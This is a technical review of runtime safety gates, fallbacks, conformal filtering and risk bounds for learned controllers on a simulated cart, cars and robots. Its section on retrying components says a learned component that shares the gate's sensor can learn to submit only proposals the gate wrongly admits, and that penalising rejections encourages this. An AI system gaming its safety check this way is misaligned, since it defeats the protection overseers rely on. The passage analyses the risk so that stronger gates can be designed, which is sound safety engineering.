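They compared the adaptive gate with a fixed threshold in two simulations. In the first, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, with random changes to its speed or steering in some runs. The second was a driving task from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tests for safe reinforcement learning. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 600 steps in the first simulation and 1,000 in the second.

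| Test | No gate | Fixed threshold | Adaptive gate, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same motion as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random steering changes | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, random speed changes | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

In the car test, the adaptive gate used the fallback for 22 to 26 steps per run instead of 10 to 18, but the car still reached every goal. In Safety Gymnasium, both gates used it for just over 40% of the steps, so the adaptive gate's advantage came from intervening at better moments. Both gates reduced the average number of goals per run there from 5.9 to about 1.2. With α = 0.1, unsafe steps fell further to 19.9, and goals fell to 0.8.

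In these results, a step counts as unsafe if the learned safety function rates it as unsafe, and the gate uses the same function to make its decisions. The table therefore does not show how many collisions the gate prevented. The loop also received feedback at every step. If the cart's loop ran one check per second, a switch would require errors in 25 consecutive checks, which would take 25 seconds.

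### Why optimisers find a model's errors

A learned model causes a different problem when an optimiser uses it to choose the best of many options. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 7.5 on average, so the optimiser will pick a plan whose predicted cost is about 2.5 too low. If the model wrongly predicts a low cost for a few dangerous plans, the optimiser will choose one of them. The more options it compares, the more likely it is to find such an error.

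A low average error on test data does not show that a model is suitable for optimisation or long predictions. Yin and Li (2025), in *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing*, illustrate this with a plant whose state x changes at the rate −|x|. A state that starts at 1 approaches zero but never passes it. The straight-line model with the lowest mean squared error between −1 and 1 predicts a constant rate of −½, so its predicted state passes zero after two time units and keeps falling. A model that predicts a rate of −x has eight times the mean squared error but is exactly right for every state the plant visits. Yin and Li prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error in the final result is at most proportional to the model's largest error at the points where the calculation uses it.

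### Trust regions

Engineers can keep an optimiser away from such errors with a trust region, an area around the current setting outside which the optimiser may not rely on the model. After each optimisation, the loop runs the reference once at the proposed setting and calculates the ratio

r = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

A common rule accepts the new setting if r is above 0.1. It halves the region's radius if r is below 0.25, and doubles it if r is above 0.75 and the optimiser reached the region's edge. Otherwise the radius stays the same.

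For example, suppose the loop tunes the cart's cruising speed v for trips of 10 m. The cost is the travel time in seconds plus a charge for energy and wear, J(v) = 10/v + 2v³. Only the reference can calculate this. At the current speed of 1 m/s, it gives a cost of 12 and a slope of −4, so driving slightly faster would help. The learned model agrees on both numbers but underestimates how quickly the charge grows:

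m(v) = 12 − 4(v − 1) + 2(v − 1)².

Without a trust region, the optimiser would choose 2 m/s, where the model predicts a cost of 10 but the true cost is 21. With an initial radius of 0.4 m/s, the loop proceeds as follows:

| Proposed speed | Predicted cost | Cost from the reference | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 10.72 | 12.63 | −0.49 | Reject, halve the radius to 0.2 |
| 1.2 m/s | 11.28 | 11.79 | 0.29 | Accept, keep the radius |

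After two checks, the cost has fallen by 0.21. The loop now adjusts the model to match the reference's cost and slope at 1.2 m/s. The slope there is positive, so the next proposed speed will be lower, towards the best speed of about 1.14 m/s.

For the method to converge, the model must match the reference's value and slope at the current setting, or any mismatch must vanish as the region shrinks. The model and reference then differ by at most Kd² at a distance d, for some constant K. The predicted improvement is roughly gd, where g is the magnitude of the slope, so r differs from 1 by at most about Kd/g. This bound halves each time the loop halves the region, so the loop eventually accepts a step unless the slope is already zero.

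The full proof also requires that the objective is smooth and has a lower limit, that the model's curvature is bounded, and that each step achieves at least a fixed share of the improvement available along the steepest direction. The slope then tends to zero. The loop usually ends at a setting that no small change can improve, though a better one may exist further away.

If the model's slope has the wrong sign, every proposal fails and the region shrinks to nothing around a poor setting. Engineers can prevent this by adding a correction a + b(v − v₀) to the model, where v₀ is the current speed and a and b are the gaps in value and slope between the model and the reference. With 20 settings, measuring the slope takes 20 extra runs of the reference, unless the reference can calculate derivatives. When the reference is a measured outcome, the improvement within a small region may be smaller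 than the noise, which makes r unreliable.

A trust region limits how far the optimiser can be misled about cost, but it does not enforce safety constraints, so each new setting the loop tries on the real cart still has to pass the gate. Proxima similarly restricts the use of its learned component by lowering its threshold after large errors, but this rule has no comparable convergence proof.

### Deciding when to relearn

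The corrections so far leave the model unchanged. If the cart's brakes have worn permanently, the loop will keep rejecting proposals and shrinking its trust region until engineers update the model. But relearning uses computing time, and the plant may have to make unusual movements to provide informative data. Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, therefore start relearning only when there is statistical evidence that the model is wrong.

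In their set-up, a sensor sends the plant's state to a remote computer, which uses a model to predict the state between transmissions. The sensor runs the same model and transmits only when the prediction is off by more than a set distance. Each transmission resets the prediction error to zero. The loop simulates the model to find how long the intervals between transmissions should be, and starts relearning the model if the observed intervals do not match.

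Let n be the number of observed intervals, m the number of simulated ones, and τ the longest interval the loop allows. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, if the model is correct, the two averages differ by

κ = τ √[((n + m)/(2nm)) ln(2/α)]

or more with a probability of at most α. The loop relearns when the difference reaches κ.

In one simulation, the state at each step was 90% of its previous value plus random noise, but the model assumed 80%. The model implied an average interval of 28.6 steps, but the first 300 intervals took 4,961 steps, an average of 16.5. The difference of 12.1 steps exceeded κ, which is 7.9 steps with τ = 100, m = 100,000 and α = 5%, so relearning started. With the correct model, the intervals became longer.

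This test needs no expensive checks, because the loop records the intervals anyway. For a linear plant with independent noise, the intervals are also independent, so errors do not cluster the way they can in a test of individual control steps. But the 5% limit applies to a single comparison, so a loop that repeats the comparison after every new interval will have more false alarms.

A wrong model can also get the average interval right. Solowjow and Trimpe built one that wrongly assumed the state would halve at each step and also overestimated the noise. The two errors cancelled out, so the predicted average was almost correct, although the right model would have doubled the intervals. They detected the problem by comparing the whole distribution of intervals. For every length, this test compares the share of observed intervals shorter than that length with the same share in the simulation.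 The threshold for the largest gap between the two shares is the formula above without τ, which gives 7.9 percentage points for the numbers in the first example.

When the sensor measures only part of the state and estimates the rest, a better model can make it transmit more often, because the model follows rapid changes that the old one smoothed out. The trigger therefore has to react to intervals between transmissions that are too long as well as too short.

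*Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)* (Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a controller that acts only when the state has drifted too far from its target, sending a pulse that should return it there. If the model is wrong, the pulse has the wrong length and the controller soon has to act again. In simulations of ten unstable plants, the average time between pulses rose from 34 to 163 ms with the wrong models to 219 to 363 ms after relearning.

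Their trigger compared 2,000 observed intervals with 10,000 simulated ones and required a difference of 66 ms. Solowjow and Trimpe's formula gives 33 ms for the same numbers, so it can detect smaller errors. But even at 100 ms per interval, collecting 2,000 intervals takes more than three minutes, and in one example the loop then gathered data for another 200 s before it updated the model. The gate or the fallback has to keep the plant safe during both periods.

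Retraining works better if it concentrates on the states that matter for the task. Yin and Li run the calculation with the current model, give more weight to training data near the points the calculation reaches, and retrain. They then repeat the process because the calculation may reach different points with the new model. In most of their tests on a chaotic system with three variables, this reduced the error of long predictions. Two weighting schemes that ignored the task did not help. The benefit was small when most of the training data already came from the relevant region.

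### When relearning slows the loop down

A loop can also keep relearning as it runs by adding new measurements to its model. Engineers often use Gaussian processes for this. A Gaussian process predicts a value by comparing the current state with stored samples, and it also estimates the uncertainty of the prediction. More samples make it more accurate, but prediction time grows in proportion to the number of samples, and update time grows with the square of that number.

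Dai, Lederer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Learning Deteriorate Control?*, show that this delay can cancel the benefit of learning. Their controller makes a plant follow a given path and uses a Gaussian process to compensate for an unknown force. If each computation takes up to Δ seconds, the loop may still be using a prediction for a state that is 2Δ old. The plant can have moved by 2FΔ since then, where F is its maximum speed, and the force can have changed by 2LFΔ, where L is the most it changes per unit of distance. The bound on the deviation from the path is therefore proportional to

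η + 2LFΔ,

where η is the largest error of the model itself. For L = 1 and F = 2, every extra 10 ms of computing time adds 0.04. If additional samples reduce η by 0.03 but slow the computation by 10 ms, the guarantee gets worse.

The same thing happened in their simulations. When the delay grew in proportion to the number of samples, the largest deviation fell until the model had about 90 samples and then rose. In another test, they kept the model at 100 samples and varied only the delay, and with the longest delays the plant could deviate further from its path than with no learned model. They also prove that updating the model during operation gives no better guarantee than a fixed model if the extra delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. This is most likely when the fixed model is already good.

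Even newer learning methods can be too slow for a control loop. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (Dai, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two fast versions of Gaussian processes take about 40 and 200 ms on a standard laptop, whereas some robot arms need a new command every millisecond. Its method therefore runs the learning on a remote computer and uses separate triggers for commands and model updates. The loop sends a new command when the deviation reaches its current limit, because commands take effect at once. Model updates take effect only after the computation finishes, so the loop adds a sample if the deviation could otherwise exceed the guaranteed bound by the end of the next computation.

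In a ten-second simulation of a seven-joint robot arm, the loop added a sample at 192 of 1,179 opportunities and sent 1,251 of 2,000 possible commands. The arm followed its path about as accurately as when the loop used every opportunity. The simulation assumed that a prediction and an update together take at most 20 ms, half as long as the faster method took on the laptop. The delay term in the paper's bound grows roughly with the square root of the computing time, so the term would be about 1.4 times as large at 40 ms.

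## What do the guarantees promise, and what can void them?

The guarantees in the previous sections differ greatly in strength. At 50 steps a second, the cart takes 180,000 steps in an hour. A proof of safety at every step rules out any collision in that hour, as long as its assumptions hold. A proof that limits the probability of a violation to 1% per hour allows the cart to hit the wall in one hour out of a hundred. A long-run error rate of 20% allows 36,000 errors in an hour. A guarantee that the average error is near a target is weaker still, because many small errors can keep the average low despite a very large one.

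| Guarantee | Designs | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step | Black-Box Simplex, gatekeeper, the gate of Hose and colleagues | Correct model and measured state, disturbances within a known bound, a safe plan at the start |
| Bounded probability of any violation in a run | Set-wise certification (described below), tests on random runs | A valid confidence set for the state and a proven fallback; for tests, the same conditions as in operation |
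| Bounded long-run error rate | Adaptive conformal filtering | Feedback after every step, and an update rule that matches the proof |
| Average error near a target | Proxima | Errors that grow with the uncertainty score; no proof |

In adaptive conformal filtering, an error means that the learned safety function over-estimated an action's safety by more than the margin, judged by a later score from the same function. It does not mean that a collision occurred. If both scores are too high, the loop records no error. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they do not certify that their learned fallback is safe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) summarises the standard form of the method, in which the error rate converges to the target instead of just staying below it. A better learned component therefore reduces interventions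 but not the long-run error rate.

Practical changes to such a rule can void its guarantee. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) describes a gate for cruise control that recalculates its margin every ten steps from the last 100. According to the paper, the proof for adaptive conformal methods does not cover these rules. *AI-coupled HPC Workflows* (2022) reports that Proxima satisfies user-set error bounds, but these bounds are only targets, and Proxima missed one in the silicon simulation.

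### When a component can try again

Many learned components submit another proposal when the gate rejects one. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues show that this can void a guarantee that looks sound. Suppose a robot faces 50 doorways, all just too narrow for it, and measures each one with a noisy sensor. The gate tests one doorway at a time and wrongly admits it with a probability of 5%. If the component keeps trying new doorways until one passes, and the measurement errors are independent, a bad proposal gets through within k tries with probability

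1 − 0.95ᵏ.

That is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The component does not have to be malicious, since trying again is enough.

If the measurement errors are related, the probability that at least one test is wrong can be lower or higher than if they were independent. When each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, that probability stays at 5% however often the component tries if all the tests go wrong together, but it reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20 if no two tests can be wrong at the same time.

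Engineers could allow ten tries and reduce the error probability of each to 0.5%, which keeps the total at 5% or less. But limiting tries does not help if the component reads the same sensor as the gate. The component can then predict which doorway the gate would pass and submit only that one, so a bad proposal can get through on the first try with probability 0.92. Training that penalises rejected proposals can encourage this, because it rewards any proposal that the gate admits, even wrongly. Synergistic Simplex, which requests a second proposal after a rejection, avoids the problem only because its proof assumes that the verifier never passes an unsafe action.

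### Certifying a set of actions at once

To fix this, the gate determines a whole set of admissible actions without relying on the component's proposal. An action is viable if it keeps the plant within its constraints and leaves the fallback able to take over. The gate fails if its set contains even one non-viable action. If this happens with probability at most ᾱ, the loop executes a non-viable proposal with probability at most ᾱ, whatever the component proposes.

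The gate executes a proposal only if it is in the set, so a non-viable proposal can get through only when the set contains a non-viable action. A component with access to the true state could pick such an action whenever the set contained one. The worst-case probability of executing a non-viable action, over all components, is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains one, and no weaker condition gives the same protection. In the example, there is a 0.92 probability that at least one bad doorway would pass the test, so the gate's true error level is 92%, not 5%.

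The gate can bring this chance down to 5% by testing each of the 50 doorways at a level of 0.1%. If measurement errors are normally distributed, a doorway then has to measure 3.09 standard deviations wider than necessary, which is less than twice the 1.64 required before.

A more general method uses a confidence set, which contains the true state with high probability. The gate admits only actions that are viable for every state in the set. Suppose the cart measures a distance of 0.60 m to the wall, and the true distance is within 5 cm of that with 99.9% probability. The gate then treats the wall as 0.55 m away. The component can submit a thousand different accelerations without raising the risk above 0.1%, because any that the gate admits can go wrong only if the true distance lies outside the interval.

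With several state variables, the confidence set must contain the true values of all of them at once. If the errors are independent, the probability that thirteen 95% intervals all contain their true values is 0.95¹³, or 51%. Wan and colleagues calculate that each interval must extend 2.89 standard deviations to either side, instead of 1.96, to raise the joint probability to 95%.

The proof also requires that every proposal pass through the gate. If the gate skips its test when the component reports high confidence, a component that always reports high confidence is never tested. Loops that use an uncertainty score to choose which steps to check have the same problem if the learned component produces the score.

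A gate usually lets engineers retrain the component without a new safety proof. Under these conditions, they can also do this for components that retry. The classic Simplex architecture is a special case in which the gate knows the exact state and applies a fixed rule.

### Adding up the risk over a run

Let ᾱₜ be the limit on the gate's failure probability at step t, whatever happened before, and η the probability that the proof done in advance, including the one for the fallback, does not hold. If neither the gate nor this proof fails, every step either executes a viable action or hands control to a fallback that can recover the plant. A violation therefore requires at least one failure. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so over T steps

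P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

The failures do not have to be independent.

Not counting η, a risk of one in a million per step adds up to 3.6% an hour at 10 steps a second, and 18% an hour at the cart's 50 steps a second. To stay below 1% over an eight-hour day at 10 steps a second, the risk per step has to be below 3.5 in 100 million. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 86 million tests without a failure to confirm this.

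The sum can greatly overstate the real risk. If a single sensor fault makes the gate fail 100 times in a row, the sum counts the fault 100 times. Engineers can avoid this by using a confidence set that is valid for the whole run. Let Γ be the probability that the true state is ever outside the set. If the gate derives the admissible actions from the set by a deterministic calculation, it adds no risk of its own, and the bound becomes Γ + η.

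Such confidence sets are harder to obtain. A guaranteed limit on sensor noise can provide them directly, but statistical versions for a moving plant need further assumptions. A margin calibrated on runs with one learned controller may fail with the next, because a new controller can take the plant into different states. Wan and colleagues show what a gate has to achieve, but they report no experiments and leave open how to compute the viable actions.

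### When two situations look the same

A gate that blocks every action never admits a bad one. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful a safe gate can be when its sensors are imperfect.

Suppose the cart approaches a doorway that is either open or closed by a glass door, and its sensor rarely detects glass. Driving on is right in one case and wrong in the other. Let β be the probability that the gate refuses to let the cart drive on when the doorway is open, and ᾱ the probability that it admits a non-viable action when the glass door is closed. Let δ be the largest difference that closing the door can make to the probability of any set of sensor readings. Then

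ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with the open doorway, where the gate admits driving on with probability 1 − β. The gate's decision depends only on the sensor readings, so closing the door can lower this probability by at most δ. The gate therefore admits driving into the glass with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Each such admission is an error, so ᾱ is at least 1 − β − δ.

If δ is 0.1 and engineers accept an ᾱ of 1%, the gate has to stop the cart at 89% or more of the open doorways. More readings can reduce these stops. Suppose each reading independently detects the glass with a probability of 10% and never raises a false alarm. The probability that 44 readings all miss the glass is then 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, so a gate that waits for 44 clear readings can let the cart through every open doorway and still keep ᾱ at 1%. But if the sensor cannot detect this kind of glass at all, δ stays at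 zero after any number of readings, and the gate has to stop the cart at 99% of open doorways. A more detailed calculation from the same readings doesn't change this, so an expensive check helps only if it provides new information, for example from a second sensor.

The cart can still be safe without finding out whether the door is closed. Engineers can keep glass doors out of its working area, so the proof does not have to cover them. The cart can also take an action that is viable in both cases, such as moving forward so slowly that its bumper absorbs any contact. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over and stop the cart.

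### When the model or the disturbance bound is wrong

Wan and colleagues' bound accounts for errors in the advance proof with a single number, η, which is hard to estimate. If the trusted model overstates the strength of the cart's brakes, every check repeats the same mistake, so running more checks does not reduce the risk. Engineers can find such an error only by comparing predictions with measured outcomes. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider it overly burdensome to assume an accurate model, because conventional control theory relies on one too. But engineers may have chosen a learned component because they had no accurate model of the plant.

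The gate also needs a correct description of the plant's surroundings. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and recognition errors carry over into the description that later checks use. A gate can then correctly prove that an action is safe in the described scene, even though the real scene is different. They recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, rather than guess.

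A guarantee against disturbances holds only for disturbances up to the size that engineers assumed. If a wet floor reduces braking to 2 m/s², even the cart verified for brakes as weak as 3.5 m/s² can hit the wall at 1.3 m/s. Verifying the cart for wet floors would prevent this, but even on dry floors it would then have to keep 1 m free in front of it at full speed, instead of 57 cm.

Engineers often have to choose the disturbance bound from data, which weakens even the strongest guarantee from a proof of safety at every step to a bound on the probability of a violation. If braking stays within the disturbance bound in all 3,000 test stops, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 stop in 1,000 exceeds it. A cart that stops 100 times a day could still have a nearly 10% chance of exceeding it on any given day.

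### When the fallback cannot recover the plant

All these guarantees except Proxima's also depend on the fallback. In the proof by Wan and colleagues, the fallback is certain to work only if every earlier set of admissible actions was correct. One wrongly admitted action may put the plant in a state from which the fallback cannot recover it, even if the gate makes no further mistakes.

Miller and colleagues say Black-Box Simplex is safe only if the fallback can recover from every safe state. But Mehmood and colleagues' gate accepts only plans that keep the system safe permanently, so safety does not depend on this condition.

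Whether a plan is permanently safe also depends on what the model includes. The F-16s' plan to circle forever is permanently safe in a model that doesn't include fuel. Real aircraft run out of fuel, so engineers have to include it in the state or set a deadline by which a human takes over. Similarly, a fallback that stops the cart doesn't work if the brakes fail.

### Faults that affect both the component and the check

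If a learned component is wrong at 1% of steps and the check misses 1% of errors, an error gets through at 1 step in 10,000, provided the two fail independently. But if half of the component's errors occur when sunlight blinds a camera that the check also uses, and the check misses all of these, an error gets through at about 1 step in 200, roughly 50 times as often. Testing the component and the check on separate data would not reveal that they fail together.

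Grosvenor and colleagues point to experience with digital control systems in the nuclear industry, where the main concern about common failures is software faults that occur in every identical copy. A second copy of the same program does not help, because it makes the same mistake at the same time. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the check differently from the component it supervises. For a learned component, this could mean using a different sensor, plant model and training data. Engineers can test how well this works by counting how often the check fails on the component's actual errors.

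### Errors in the gate's own code

The proofs in these papers cover the algorithms, not the program that runs on the cart. A wrong sign in one line of that program could make the gate admit the actions it should reject. Formal verification can prove properties of the program itself, but it used to take too much expert work for most projects.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A gate is a good candidate for this method because it is usually a much smaller program than the learned component it supervises.

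The properties proved in that project are narrower than those a gate needs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of the processor and operating system. A gate that admits every action could satisfy these properties. Engineers would also have to state the gate's rule as a property, for instance that it never admits an action for which the remaining distance is shorter than the braking distance.

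They would also have to prove that the gate finishes on time, and that its parts work together if it runs on several processors. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, says the project covered only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. The project's proofs would therefore not apply to a cart that runs 15 checks in parallel.

### The cost of a strict gate

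Critics object that gates with strong guarantees intervene too often. Miller and colleagues measured this in simulations in which vehicles follow a leader. A gate that computed reachable sets let the untrusted controller drive 19.5% of the time in a cruise-control task, 7% in a task with turning vehicles and 48% in an aircraft task. With their learned switching rule, the untrusted controller drove 65%, 57% and 89% of the time. The reachable-set gate let it drive more in two tasks with an additional obstacle. There, the untrusted controller drove 78% of the time with one follower and 54% with four, compared with 53% and 47% under the learned rule. Neither method caused a violation in 100 random runs of each task.

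These shares do not measure how well the vehicles did their job. The aim was to follow closely, but with turning vehicles the follower's average distance from its leader was 177 units under the learned rule and 99 under the reachable-set gate. The learned rule's safety is also less certain. Miller and colleagues' proof covers only the best-scoring rule, and the two tasks with obstacles show that training does not always find that rule. For each task, 100 clean runs show only that the failure probability is below 3%. But outside the cruise-control task, the reachable-set gate had no proof of safety either, because it checked only a limited time ahead and did not test whether the fallback could still recover.

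*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a gate does not have to reduce performance if the component learns with the gate in place. The argument considers a perfect gate, which replaces an action with a safe one if the action could take the plant out of its largest safe set, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A controller acting through this gate can therefore produce any safe behaviour but no unsafe ones. If learning finds the best controller for the plant with its gate, that controller performs as well as the best controller that is always safe, though an unsafe controller might still do better.

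A gate added after training has no such guarantee. The controller may keep outputting the same unsafe action, and the plant may oscillate as the gate repeatedly overrides it.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect gates on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. The car had to reach a goal in one task and drive fast along a circle inside a square wall in the other. The first gate simulated a learned fallback until the car stopped. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, each of 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The second gate relied only on a learned safety function and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two training methods that had no gate. With either gate, the car's final performance matched or exceeded what those methods achieved. In the circle task, the car learned faster with the first gate, probably because it wasted less time on attempts that ended at the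 wall.

The theorem applies only to a perfect gate, which engineers can rarely build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard way to compute the largest safe set does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Their simulating gate could also run its check at every step.

Even when checks are slow, learning can recover some of the lost performance. The cart that stopped 0.3 m from the wall did so because the gate rejected a request to postpone braking by another 0.3 s. A component trained with this gate could learn to request only 0.14 s, which the gate would accept, and the cart would stop 2 cm from the wall. But training cannot remove the margin for errors in the trusted model. If the gate adds 20 cm for these errors, it rejects every plan predicted to stop the cart less than 20 cm from the wall.
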